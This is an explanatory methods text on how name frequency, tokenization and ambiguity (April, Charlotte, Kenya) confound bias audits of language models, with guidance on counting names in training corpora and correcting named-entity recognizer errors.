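
### Are rare names closer to unpleasant words?

If models associated rare names with bad qualities, rarity alone could produce a racial gap. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They placed each name after "This person's name is" and compared the name's embedding with those of pleasant and unpleasant words. In BERT, more frequent non-white names tended to be closer to the pleasant words, with a rank correlation of .492.

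This result is often the one people remember, but it is fragile. The table gives the correlation for each model with two standard word lists, one of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and one of 8 each:

| Word list | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words each | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| 8 words each | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |

With the longer list, the correlation is near zero in GPT-2 and T5 and slightly negative in XLNet. With the shorter list, it disappears even in BERT.

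Familiarity had the opposite effect for gender. The more common a woman's name was, the closer BERT placed it to words about family and the farther from words about careers, with a correlation of −.553. XLNet had a weaker correlation of −.333, and GPT-2 and T5 had almost none. At least in BERT, a list of rare women's names would probably understate the stereotype, because the model had less chance to learn it for those names.

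The measure itself may also be flawed. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they calculated how much closer white names were to pleasant words than Black names were, and compared this score with five local measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

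Each number below is the strength of the relationship on a standardized scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Local measure | No controls | Controlling for the frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias, from a reaction-time test | 0.23* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias, from a survey | 0.23* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.08 |
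| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 |

The tweets appeared less biased against Black people in areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment, which was already a reason to doubt the result. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of the counted names that were Black names, no relationship remained significant.

Their explanation is that English uses positive words more often than negative ones, and that embedding methods tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those names end up near the negative words. They conclude that the score mostly measures how rare Black names are. This is convincing for the attitude measures but less so for segregation, whose coefficient of −0.12 is no smaller than the one that had been significant with controls for poverty, education and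 population.

Word frequency can also distort measures of gender bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) shuffled the words of a corpus, which destroys any real association between them. Two common embedding methods still tended to rate frequent words as male. A simpler measure, based directly on which words occur together, showed no clear dependence on frequency.

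Both studies used methods that give a word the same embedding everywhere, whereas BERT computes a new one for each sentence, so they don't prove that the .492 is an artifact. But the .492 also disappears with the shorter word list. Together, the studies and that result are a good reason not to cite it as evidence that models are biased against people with rare names.

A model's decisions are more relevant to an audit than distances between its embeddings. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that how often names appeared in the corpus affected which résumés a model selected.

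### The finding that an erratum withdrew

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether a model adjusts its embedding of a rare name to the context as much as it does for a common name. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing Taylor, a name with almost as many male as female births, and replaced Taylor with every other name in turn. For example, "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Then they measured how similar each name's embeddings were across the 1,000 sentences.

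The embeddings of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its embeddings across sentences ranged from −.523 to −.763, depending on the model and layer. If this carries over to an audit, a detailed job description might change the model's representation of "Latisha" less than its representation of "Emily". The experiment didn't test model outputs, so this is only a possibility.

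They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the model relies too heavily on the few contexts in which it has seen a rare name. That explanation depended on a second measurement, which tracked how far a name's embedding moves from its starting value as it passes through the model. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a programming error in that measurement. After correcting it, he could no longer show a significant correlation between a name's frequency and how far its embedding moves.

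The erratum removes the main evidence for the claim of overfitting, which is still in the paper's title. It does not affect the other results, including the counts, the tokenization figures and the smaller changes across contexts.

### Holding group or token length fixed

Demographic group and token length are correlated, so simply comparing names across groups cannot show which of the two affects a model. An and Rudinger separated them by sorting names into 24 sets, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three lengths in BERT tokens. They aimed for 30 names in each set, or 720 in all, but found only 686 because few Asian names take three tokens.

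They tested the names on Social IQa, a collection of questions about everyday social situations with three possible answers. The correct answer shouldn't depend on what the people are called. The researchers generated many wrong answers and recorded which ones fooled the model. With Nichelle in the text, for example, 5,457 of the wrong answers contained the word "violent", and the model chose 183 of them:

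success rate = 183 / 5,457 ≈ 3.4%

Repeating this calculation for 736 words gives each name a list of 736 success rates, called a success-rate vector. If names had no effect on the model's answers, the vectors would differ only by chance.

To compare two sets of names, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each set to get one reference point per set. They then assigned every name to the nearer point and checked how often that point belonged to the name's own set. An accuracy of about 50 percent means the sets are indistinguishable.

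For BERT, accuracy was close to 100 percent in most comparisons. The method perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all the names were single tokens, so token length cannot explain that difference. It also separated Black women's single-token names from their three-token names, which race and gender cannot explain. However, it could not separate the single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

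The experiment did not hold corpus frequency fixed. Single-token names are more frequent, so the apparent effect of splitting could be an effect of familiarity. High accuracy doesn't mean a large effect, because with 736 numbers per name, small but consistent differences are enough to separate two sets of names. It also doesn't indicate which group is worse off.

An and Rudinger then tried to remove the differences by fine-tuning BERT (training it further) on questions in which names from all the sets appeared equally often. This had little effect, which suggests that the model had acquired most of its responses to names in its original training.

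A more recent test of a search model also found that splitting doesn't account for everything. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* examined how ColBERTv2, which is built on BERT, scores professional profiles when only the first name changes. The test used 60 names, 44 of which the tokenizer splits. For query words such as "who" and "is", race and gender labels accounted for 35 percent of the variation between names, and 33 percent after adjusting for the number of pieces. For words such as "experienced" and the job title, the adjustment lowered the figure from 27 to 22 percent. Labels assigned at random would account for about 12 percent.

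The same study replaced Emily with invented strings such as "Zephyrox". The score changed by 13.7 percent on average, compared with 11.4 percent for swaps between white and Black names such as Emily and Lakisha. Each figure averages only five pairs, so the difference between them means little. But the invented strings changed the score about as much as the racial swaps did, even though nobody has these names and they have no demographic association. An audit that includes names unknown to the model may be partly measuring its reaction to unfamiliar strings.

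### Rare in birth records, common in text

The source of a study's name frequencies also matters. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) uses the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names from 139 years of American birth records. It puts both sets into Social IQa questions and compares the answers of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa.

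Before fine-tuning, only BERT's error rates differed significantly between the two sets. The layer that picks the answer had presumably not been trained yet, so this difference is hard to interpret. After fine-tuning, no model's error rates differed significantly between the sets.

The consistency of the answers still did. Jeoung and colleagues measured it as the chance that two names drawn from the same set get the same answer:

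agreement = sum of n(n − 1) over the three answers / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of names that got a particular answer and N is the number of names in the set. If 180 of 200 names get the first answer, 15 the second and 5 the third, agreement is 0.82. After fine-tuning, agreement was 1.2 to 2.2 percent higher for the frequent names, depending on the model. Men's and women's names did not differ significantly.

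Rare names made the answers slightly less predictable but no less accurate. In an audit, this would mainly add noise. It would produce a gap between groups only if the stray answers mostly shifted in the same direction.

The fine-tuning data may have contributed. In the Social IQa training questions, the most frequent tenth of American first names accounts for 97 percent of all first-name uses, so the models saw very few examples of the rest.

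The "least frequent" names are not all rare in text. One of them, Navajo, is also the name of a people and a language and appears often. A name that is rare among American babies may also be common in text from other countries. The comparison therefore mixes rare names with ambiguous ones, and perhaps with some that were common in the models' training data.

### Does splitting itself still matter?

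The newest evidence on token length seems contradictory. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) found that splitting a string into several tokens makes a model much less likely to write it. But Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names their models preferred had no fewer tokens than the others.

Lesci and colleagues used the fact that the size of a tokenizer's vocabulary is arbitrary. If the vocabulary holds 32,000 entries, the 32,000th string gets a token and the 32,001st doesn't, although they are about equally frequent. A sudden jump in a model's behavior at the cut-off must therefore come from having a token, not from frequency. They trained their own models and compared strings in a window of 5,000 around the cut-off.

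In a model with 57 million parameters, having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. The factor was about 2.7 with 850 million parameters and much the same with 340 million. The effect didn't shrink during training. It may well persist in larger models, though these experiments can't establish that.

This experiment separates the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity better than any of the studies of names. But it measures how likely a model is to write a string, while most audits put the name in the prompt and ask the model about something else. A model could be less likely to write "DeAndre" than a more common name and still recommend the same salary for both people.

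The fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues comes closer, because the answer is a name. If split names are less probable, the models should have chosen them less often. There are several possible reasons why they apparently didn't:

- The prompt contained both names, so the model only had to copy one. That is much easier than producing a name unaided.
- The researchers used only popular names, so the test excluded the rare ones that tokenizers split most.
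- The models were larger than those of Lesci and colleagues. They had also received training in following instructions.
- The researchers judged token length from a plot and then left it out of their statistical model, so a small effect could have escaped them.

The models were also between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second, which makes a small effect harder to see in a plot. The paper isn't entirely clear about which models were tested. It mentions six but gives results for five, and the versions of Llama and Gemma in the results differ from those in the description of the method.

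The preference for popular names appeared in all five models, while the preference for names associated with white people reversed in two of them. This fits the idea that familiarity affects the choice more than splitting does, at least among fairly common names.

Research on unusual tokenization gives some support to that idea. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split ordinary text in random ways that the models had never seen in training. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4 percent of their performance, and stronger models generally coped better. Current models can evidently recognize many familiar words from unfamiliar pieces. A rare name differs because the model has seen its usual pieces but has seldom seen the name itself. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found large differences between languages,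 models and tasks, so the result for English may not extend to names from other languages.

A single experiment could settle much of this. For each racial and gender group, researchers would choose common and rare names, including some of each that the tokenizer keeps whole and some that it splits. They would give the same models three tasks: to write a name unaided, to choose between two names in the prompt, and to suggest a salary for a named person. If splitting affected only the first task, both recent findings could be right. If salaries differed between common and rare names but not between whole and split ones, auditors would need to match names by how common they are and could worry less about how they are tokenized.

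Rare names that the tokenizer keeps as a single token would be the hardest to find. Some stay whole because they are short. Others, such as Essence, may have their own token only because they are also words, and including them would reintroduce ambiguity into the experiment. To choose the names, researchers would need to know how often each string refers to a person.

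## Counting a name as a string and as a person

A string count includes every use of a capitalized form such as "Charlotte", while a person count includes only its uses as someone's name. A search tool can return a string count in under a second. A person count is always an estimate, because a reviewer or a program has to check a sample of the sentences.

### Choosing a corpus

The best corpus for counting names is the one the model was trained on, and a few developers publish theirs. The OLMo models were trained on Dolma, and the Pythia models on the Pile. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) made the training text of another open model, BLOOM, searchable. For some models only an approximation exists, such as RedPajama for the training text of the original LLaMA. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) studied ten corpora, including RedPajama, and listed the models associated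 with them.

The companies behind the leading closed models disclose little about their training text, so an audit of GPT, Claude or Gemini needs a substitute, usually a large sample of the web. A specialized corpus is a riskier substitute. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes about 1.3 billion news articles by year, which lets a researcher exclude articles newer than the model. But news is full of politicians, cities and dates, so it would probably make Donald, Charlotte and April look more common than they are in a mixed corpus.

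Raw counts from different corpora are not comparable. C4 has about 154 billion tokens and OpenWebText about 8 billion, so a name used at the same rate in both has a count roughly 20 times as high in C4. Uses per billion tokens are a better measure.

### How the search tools work

Rereading a trillion words for every name would take far too long, so the tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the occurrences of "Charlotte" are therefore next to each other in the list. The tool finds the first and last of them and subtracts their places in the list to get the count, which takes about as long for a name with a million uses as for one with ten. In RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

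A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed version that takes up 44 percent as much space as the text but is slower to search. Counting a string of ten characters or fewer takes up to 0.4 seconds.

| Tool | Text it covers | What it matches | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data? | Ten corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama | Words and phrases | Number of documents containing a name |
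| Infini-gram | Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 | Tokens | Fast counts in the training text of open models |
| Infini-gram mini | The Pile, DCLM-baseline and web pages from early 2025 | Raw characters | Exact spellings and recent web text |

Both infini-gram tools have a public web page and a programming interface, so a researcher doesn't have to build an index to count a few hundred names.

### Which occurrences to count

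The tools match exactly what the researcher enters, which is not always the whole word. In a search for raw characters, "Ana" also matches "Analysis" and "Anaheim". One way to exclude these is to count the string with a space in front and subtract every case in which another letter follows:

whole-word count = count of " Ana" − sum of the counts of " Ana" + each letter

The 300 names on the list by An and colleagues need 27 queries each, or 8,100 in all. At 0.4 seconds per query, this takes less than an hour. Names that follow a quotation mark, a bracket or a line break need separate queries.

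Searching for tokens avoids most of these false matches, but if the tokenizer splits Emilee into "Emi" and "lee", a search for Emi also counts every Emilee. A word's tokens also depend on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. *Counting Clues* (2025), a study of medical exam questions, counted diseases in Dolma and RedPajama and combined all these versions in a single query, because they all refer to the same disease. For names, it makes sense to combine the versions with and without the space, but not the capitalized and lower-case versions, since "hunter" should not count toward "Hunter". According to the same study, infini-gram only approximates the counts of very frequent strings. This probably applies to combined queries, because a simple count is exact by design.

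Ordinary words such as "Precious" are still counted when they are capitalized at the start of a sentence or in a headline. Leaving out sentence starts would remove many of these words but also many real people, since sentences often begin with a name. It is usually better to keep sentence starts and exclude the ordinary words in the person count. Both counts have to treat sentence starts the same way, because otherwise a name could seem to refer to more people than it has occurrences.

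Duplicates need a similar decision. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are exact copies of others. This is expected in the Pile, because its builders included some sources several times. Copies belong in the count if the model was trained on them, but in a stand-in corpus they mostly add noise. In both cases it helps to record how many different documents contain the name as well, because a model learns less about the name from a novel that mentions its heroine Charlotte 900 times than from 900 pages about different Charlottes.

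The audit puts one spelling of a name into the prompt, so that is the spelling to count. José and Jose need separate counts, and so do Marquis and Marquise.

### Counting full names

A first and last name together are much less ambiguous than a first name alone. "Virginia" often refers to the state, while "Virginia Woolf" almost always refers to the writer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted full names to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more accurate about people whose names appear often on the web.

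They took names and birth dates from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, and kept names of exactly two words without accents or other special characters. They counted each name in the first 100 million lines of C4, about 3.6 billion words, and sorted the names into four bands: 2,000 or more mentions, 200 to 1,999, 20 to 199, and 5 to 19. They looked up candidates on Wikipedia by hand and dropped any name that could refer to more than one entry, until they had 100 names per band. They also matched the birth dates so that each band had the same 100.

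GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 percent of the people in the top band and 23 percent in the bottom one. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99 and 9 percent. OpenAI has not published the training text of either model, yet a count from about 2 percent of C4 predicted very well what both had learned. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use another corpus as a stand-in for a model's training text.

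Grouping such counts into bands is also sensible. Each of the two middle bands covers a tenfold range, so an error of 10 or 20 percent in a count moves few names into another band.

The method is less suitable for first-name audits. A count of "Virginia Woolf" misses every sentence that mentions her only as Virginia, and a count for the first name would have to include Virginias with every surname. Forum posts, children's stories and family blogs often use no surnames. The Wikipedia check wouldn't work either, because hardly any first name belongs to only one notable person. Recalling Woolf's birthday is also different from learning that people called Virginia are mostly women.

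### From strings to people

The usual way to estimate a person count has four steps:

1. Search for the name and note the string count.
2. Draw a random sample of the occurrences, each with its surrounding text.
3. Run a named-entity recognizer on the sample and count the occurrences that it labels as a person.
4. Scale up to the whole corpus.

The last step is a simple proportion:

labeled count = string count × (occurrences labeled as a person / occurrences sampled)

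Suppose "Charlotte" occurs a million times in a corpus, and the recognizer labels it as a person in 240 of 1,000 sampled sentences. The labeled count is then 240,000. (These numbers, like the later ones for Charlotte, are invented.)

The sample has to be random. A suffix array sorts the occurrences of a name by the text that follows, so the first thousand results for "April" could be almost entirely dates such as "April 1". The researcher should pick random positions between the first and last result and take no more than one occurrence from each document.

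The number of sentences to sample depends on how often the name refers to a person. If it does so in about 30 percent of sentences, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 sentences and roughly 9 with a sample of 100. For names that seldom refer to people, the margin is small in percentage points but large relative to the share. If 8 of 400 sampled sentences are about people, the true share could be from 1 to 4 percent, so the person count is uncertain by a factor of four. Estimating a share of 2 percent to within a fifth of its value takes about 4,700 sentences.

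Fetching the text can take longer than analyzing it. Xu and colleagues report that their tool needs up to 2 seconds to retrieve a 100-character snippet, so retrieving 1,000 snippets for each of 300 names, one at a time, could take up to about a week. Running many requests at once, or downloading part of the corpus and searching it locally, is much faster. Longer snippets are worth retrieving, because recognizers rely on context and many sentences are longer than 100 characters.

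Some first names, such as Parker, are also surnames. A recognizer labels "Susan Parker" as one person, and a script that searches for "Parker" anywhere in the label would wrongly count it as a first name. The script should count only labels that begin with the name. Even then, it is unclear without the rest of the document whether "Parker said" refers to someone by first name or surname.

### Recognizers miss some groups more than others

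If a recognizer missed the same fraction of every name's uses, all the counts would be too low, but comparisons between names would still be right. With older recognizers, the fraction missed varied considerably from name to name.

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five recognizers (Flair, Stanford's CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy) on American baby names from 1880 to 2018. They inserted the names into nine templates. One was the name alone, and the others were short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person". They counted an error whenever a recognizer gave the name a label other than "person" or no label. They calculated each error rate twice, once with every name counting equally and once with each name weighted by the number of babies who received it that year.

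In the "is a person" template, women's names had higher weighted error rates than men's for every recognizer. Without weights, the same was true with four marginal exceptions. The weighted result is the more serious one, because it means that the errors affected popular names. The most common names that Flair got wrong in this template for 2018 show why ambiguous names matter so much here:

| Women's name | Births | Label | Men's name | Births | Label |
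|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 12,940 | Place | Christian | 6,509 | Other |
| Sofia | 7,621 | Place | Jordan | 4,646 | Place |
| Victoria | 7,089 | Place | Roman | 4,364 | Other |
| Madison | 7,036 | Place | Kaiden | 2,832 | Place |
| Aurora | 4,785 | Place | King | 2,579 | None |

All five of the women's names are also places. Together, 39,471 girls received them, compared with 20,930 boys for the five men's names.

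Newer versions were not always better. CoreNLP 3.8 gave June no label, and version 3.9 labeled it a date. Part of the cause may be the text used to train the recognizers. Women's names made up only 42 percent of the names in the training portions of two standard datasets, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, but 62 percent of the distinct names in the birth records.

The test is an imperfect guide to counting because real text seldom consists of sentences like "Charlotte is a person", and a recognizer that tends to label "Charlotte" as the city will often be right in a newspaper. But a researcher who used one of these recognizers without checking it would probably have greatly undercounted the women called Charlotte in a model's training text.

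In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) looked at race as well. They used 123 names in eight groups and put every possible trio of names into sentence templates such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", producing 217 million sentences. The table gives the percentage of names that four of their six recognizers labeled as people. In the table, "ELMo" means a recognizer built on the language model ELMo, which processes words letter by letter.

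| Group | spaCy small | spaCy large | CoreNLP | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30 | 89 | 79 | 89 |
| Black men | 35 | 78 | 89 | 90 |
| Hispanic women | 37 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Hispanic men | 46 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| Muslim women | 43 | 83 | 87 | 81 |
| Muslim men | 50 | 83 | 95 | 93 |
| White women | 56 | 96 | 97 | 91 |
| White men | 77 | 93 | 97 | 91 |

Every recognizer except the one built on ELMo identified White names most accurately. The ELMo recognizer's accuracy varied least between groups, and the names it identified least accurately included Jana and Santiago, which it often labeled as places. The researchers repeated the test by replacing the names in 289 real news sentences and found a similar pattern. Without capital letters, accuracy fell to between 3 and 30 percent for CoreNLP and spaCy.

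Such differences can badly distort comparisons of person counts. Suppose a researcher uses the small spaCy recognizer to match a Black woman's name with a white man's name, and the labeled counts are equal. If both names have the average accuracy for their group, the white man's name is actually 40 percent as common as the Black woman's. With the large version, the error would be 4 percent.

These results are old, and a recognizer from 2019 is a poor default today. In the newest comparison, Pham and colleagues also ran their test of unusual names on Flair and a commercial tool, PrivateAI. Flair found 96.5 percent of the popular names and an average of 76 percent of the unusual ones, fewer than GPT-5-mini but more than GPT-5 or GPT-4o. PrivateAI found 99.5 percent of the popular names but only 63 percent of the unusual ones. The study groups names by what they resemble, not by race, so it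 doesn't show whether the gaps that Mishra and colleagues found have closed.

### Other ways to find the people

Of the alternatives to a recognizer, counting patterns takes the least computation, because a search tool can do it directly. "Named April" and "April" followed by a common surname nearly always refer to people. Checking 300 names against 1,000 surnames takes 300,000 queries, or less than two hours at 20 milliseconds each. The result is a rough lower limit, since patterns miss most mentions, and it includes some false matches, such as a dog named Hunter or a hurricane named Irma. Comparing names this way requires the patterns to catch about the same fraction of each name's uses. That is doubtful for a name with one famous bearer, because writers don't need to introduce that person with a phrase like "a man named Donald".

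Entity linking goes further than a recognizer because it tries to match each mention to an entry in a reference work. It can then distinguish Charlotte Brontë from the city of Charlotte and from Charlotte Church, and show how many uses of "Donald" refer to Donald Trump. But most people have no entry in any reference work, and linking programs handle them poorly.

A language model can also do the labeling. This task is easier than the one Pham and colleagues set, because the researcher already knows which word is in question and can ask whether it refers to a person. When Pham and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider that unusual words might be names and added an example, it found 95 percent of the unusual names, up from 78 percent. They regard such hints as impractical for protecting privacy, because nobody knows in advance which names will cause trouble, but that objection doesn't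 apply to counting names. The gain is likely to be smaller in ordinary text, however, because the example closely resembled the test.

Small models are riskier to use for labeling. In texts with organization-like names, 12 percent of the names that Llama 3.1 8B reported did not match the real ones, mostly because the model made them up. Labeling with the same model that is being audited also risks circularity. A model that has learned little about a name may fail to label it, and the low count would then seem to explain the model's behavior in the audit.

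### Correcting the count

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, use the example of Cloud, an English noun that is also a name, especially in China, where people often choose English nouns as names. They argue that a frequency count should include "Cloud" only where it is a name, and suggest measuring the error by hand on part of the data. The hand check supplies two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the recognizer's person labels that are right, and recall is the share of real person mentions that it finds. The correction is then:

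person count = labeled count × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false labels. Dividing by recall adds the people whom the recognizer missed.

In the example of Charlotte, the recognizer labeled 240 of 1,000 sentences as being about a person. Suppose the researcher reads 200 of these and finds that 180 really are, so precision is 0.90. For recall, the researcher also has to read sentences that the recognizer did not label. Suppose 20 of 200 turn out to be about a person after all. That is 10 percent, or 76 of the 760 unlabeled sentences:

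people found = 240 × 0.90 = 216

people missed = 760 × 0.10 = 76

recall = 216 / (216 + 76) ≈ 0.74

person count = 240,000 × 0.90 / 0.74 ≈ 292,000

The uncorrected count was too low by 18 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty from the hand check comes from estimating how many people were missed. The 10 percent figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, which alone could shift the person count by about 32,000 in either direction. It therefore helps to read more unlabeled sentences than labeled ones.

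Reading 400 sentences for each of 300 names would take more than 300 hours at ten seconds per sentence. A researcher will therefore want to check a few names of each type, such as names that are also cities or months, and apply the result to the rest. This works reasonably well for recall but not for precision, because precision depends on how often the name refers to a person. Suppose a recognizer finds 90 percent of the uses that refer to people and wrongly labels 10 percent of the other uses as people. Its precision is 99 percent for a name that refers to a person in 95 percent of its uses, but only 50 percent for a name that does so in 10 percent. This may partly explain why nearly half of the person labels in MS MARCO were wrong.

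The false-positive rate, which is the share of other uses that the recognizer wrongly labels as people, is safer to carry over from one name to another. With it, the correction becomes:

share of uses that are people = (labeled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The recognizer labeled Charlotte as a person in 24 of the 708 sentences where the name meant something else, a false-positive rate of 3.4 percent. The formula gives (0.24 − 0.034) / (0.74 − 0.034) ≈ 0.29, the same as before. Suppose the recognizer labels another city name, Madison, as a person in 60 percent of the sentences containing it. The corrected share is 80 percent using Charlotte's recall and false-positive rate, but only 73 percent using Charlotte's precision and recall.

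Both versions assume that the recognizer handles the two names about equally well, but the results by race and gender suggest that this may not always be true. The hand-checked names should include some from every demographic group in the audit. Otherwise, the correction could carry the recognizer's bias into the person counts. Each new corpus also needs a new check, since a recognizer that does well on news may do badly on forum posts.

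People make mistakes in this task too. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, respondents mistook 40 percent of well-known places and things for people, although the researchers had designed those texts to fit both readings. Checkers should see more than two sentences at a time. Two people should agree on how to label awkward cases, such as pets, hurricanes, and the spider Charlotte in *Charlotte's Web*, and then check the same sample independently.

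## Sorting names by comparing the two counts

Once a researcher has a string count and a corrected person count for every name, they can sort the names by person count and person share. The person count is how many chances the model had to learn the string as someone's name. The person share, the person count divided by the string count, is the fraction of the string's uses that referred to people.

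| | High person share | Low person share |
|---|---|---|
| High person count | Usable | Ambiguous |
| Low or moderate person count | Rare | Ambiguous and rare |
| Person count near zero | Unknown | Unknown as a name |

A name with a low share usually has a high string count, because uses of the string in its other meaning add to the total. "Usable" means only that the name passes these two checks.

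Sorting names requires both the person count and its share of the total count. A name with 95 person uses out of 100 has the same share as one with 95,000 out of 100,000, but the model has probably learned far less about the rarer name. A person count of 50,000 could belong to a name that always refers to people, or to one that appears a million times and usually refers to a city.

Using a string count alone is worse still. *OSCaR* (2020), a study of how to reduce bias in word embeddings, started with the 1,000 most popular American names for each gender and kept those among the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, so that it would use only words with reliable embeddings. The resulting list of men's names includes Hunter, Chase, Austin, Angel and Miles. The embedding of "miles" may well be reliable, but it mostly reflects the unit of distance rather than the name.

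### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. In this example, the researcher treats a share below 0.4 as low, a person count of 10,000 or more as high, and a person count below 20 as near zero.

| Name | String count | Labeled as a person | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 0.06 | Ambiguous |
| Charlotte | 400,000 | 140,000 | 0.35 | Ambiguous before correction |
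| Emily | 300,000 | 285,000 | 0.95 | Usable |
| Lakisha | 900 | 800 | 0.89 | Rare |
| A fifth name | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | Unknown |

April appears more than three times as often as Emily when every occurrence of the string is counted, but Emily is nearly five times as common when only uses as a person's name are counted.

April is not rare as a name, however. It refers to a person 75 times as often as Lakisha does in the training data, so the model has probably learned that April is a woman's name. The problem is that associations from the word's other 940,000 uses may affect the output. Lakisha has almost no other meanings, but the model has had few examples of it to learn from.

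The result for Charlotte depends on the correction for the recognizer's mistakes. Suppose a hand check of sentences containing "Charlotte" gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70:

person count = 140,000 × 0.95 / 0.70 = 190,000

person share = 190,000 / 400,000 = 0.475

Charlotte is now above the cut-off and counts as usable. With the same precision, it stays above 0.4 only if recall is below about 0.83. A researcher therefore can't classify the name without knowing whether the recognizer finds 70 or 85 percent of the Charlottes.

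Applying Charlotte's precision and recall to Emily would give about 387,000 people, more than the 300,000 times the string occurs. If Emily's precision is also 0.95, its recall must be at least 0.90. A researcher who gets a share above 1 can tell that the borrowed correction is wrong, but can't detect the error this way if the share is wrong and still below 1.

For the fifth name, six occurrences are too few to estimate a share. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, and it works better than the usual margin of error when the numbers are small:

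(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of occurrences, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 3 out of 6, the interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the name could refer mostly to people or mostly to something else. Even 6 out of 6 would give a lower limit of only 0.61. For Lakisha, 800 out of 900 gives an interval from 0.87 to 0.91.

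These intervals treat the corpus as a sample of the kind of text the model was trained on. If the corpus is the actual training text, the share of 3 out of 6 is exact, apart from labeling errors, but three uses are still probably too few for the model to have learned much.

### Real counts for May, John and Kenya

No published study appears to compare string counts and person counts of first names directly. The closest data are in the appendix to Wilson and Caliskan's study of résumé screening. They tested three embedding models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. Each résumé had one of 120 first names at the top, with the surname Williams. For every name, the appendix gives the Dolma counts of the first name and the full name.

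A string followed by "Williams" nearly always refers to a person. Dividing the full-name count by the first-name count therefore gives a rough index of how often the string is a person's name. The last column shows this index for nine of the names:

| Name | First name alone | With "Williams" | "Williams" per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamika | 170,511 | 1,749 | 10,257 |
| John | 221,590,163 | 643,330 | 2,903 |
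| Grant | 24,524,525 | 56,117 | 2,288 |
| Sarah | 30,459,680 | 32,882 | 1,080 |
| Virginia | 55,841,100 | 11,137 | 199 |
| Hope | 57,316,784 | 3,952 | 69 |
| Kenya | 21,286,328 | 588 | 28 |
| May | 280,705,894 | 4,494 | 16 |
| Mohammad | 4,590,241 | 3 | 0.7 |

The string "May" appears more often than "John", but "John Williams" appears 143 times as often as "May Williams". The composer John Williams accounts for some of that difference, but hardly all of it.

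Kenya is probably both ambiguous and rare as a first name. The string occurs 52 times as often as Keisha, yet "Keisha Williams" occurs almost twice as often as "Kenya Williams". If the surname is about equally common among women with either name, Dolma contains fewer mentions of people called Kenya than of people called Keisha. Even if the prompt made it clear that Kenya is a person, the model would still have been trained on few examples of people with that name.

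The index is skewed because the surname Williams is more common in some groups than in others. Mohammad almost always refers to a person, but hardly anyone is called Mohammad Williams. The surname is far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, which raises the figure for Tamika. A fair version would use many surnames, or a recognizer.

Comparing the two counts can also reveal mistakes. Lawanda supposedly occurs 1.2 million times in Dolma, more often than Aisha, but only 121 times with the surname Williams. Lawanda has no other common meaning in English, so the string count is probably wrong.

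Wilson and Caliskan used only the string counts to choose their names. For their main test, they looked for white names about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. The most frequent Black man's name was Jackson, and the white names closest to 5.5 times its frequency were May and John. But "May Williams" is only half as frequent as "Jackson Williams", and "John Williams" is 71 times as frequent.

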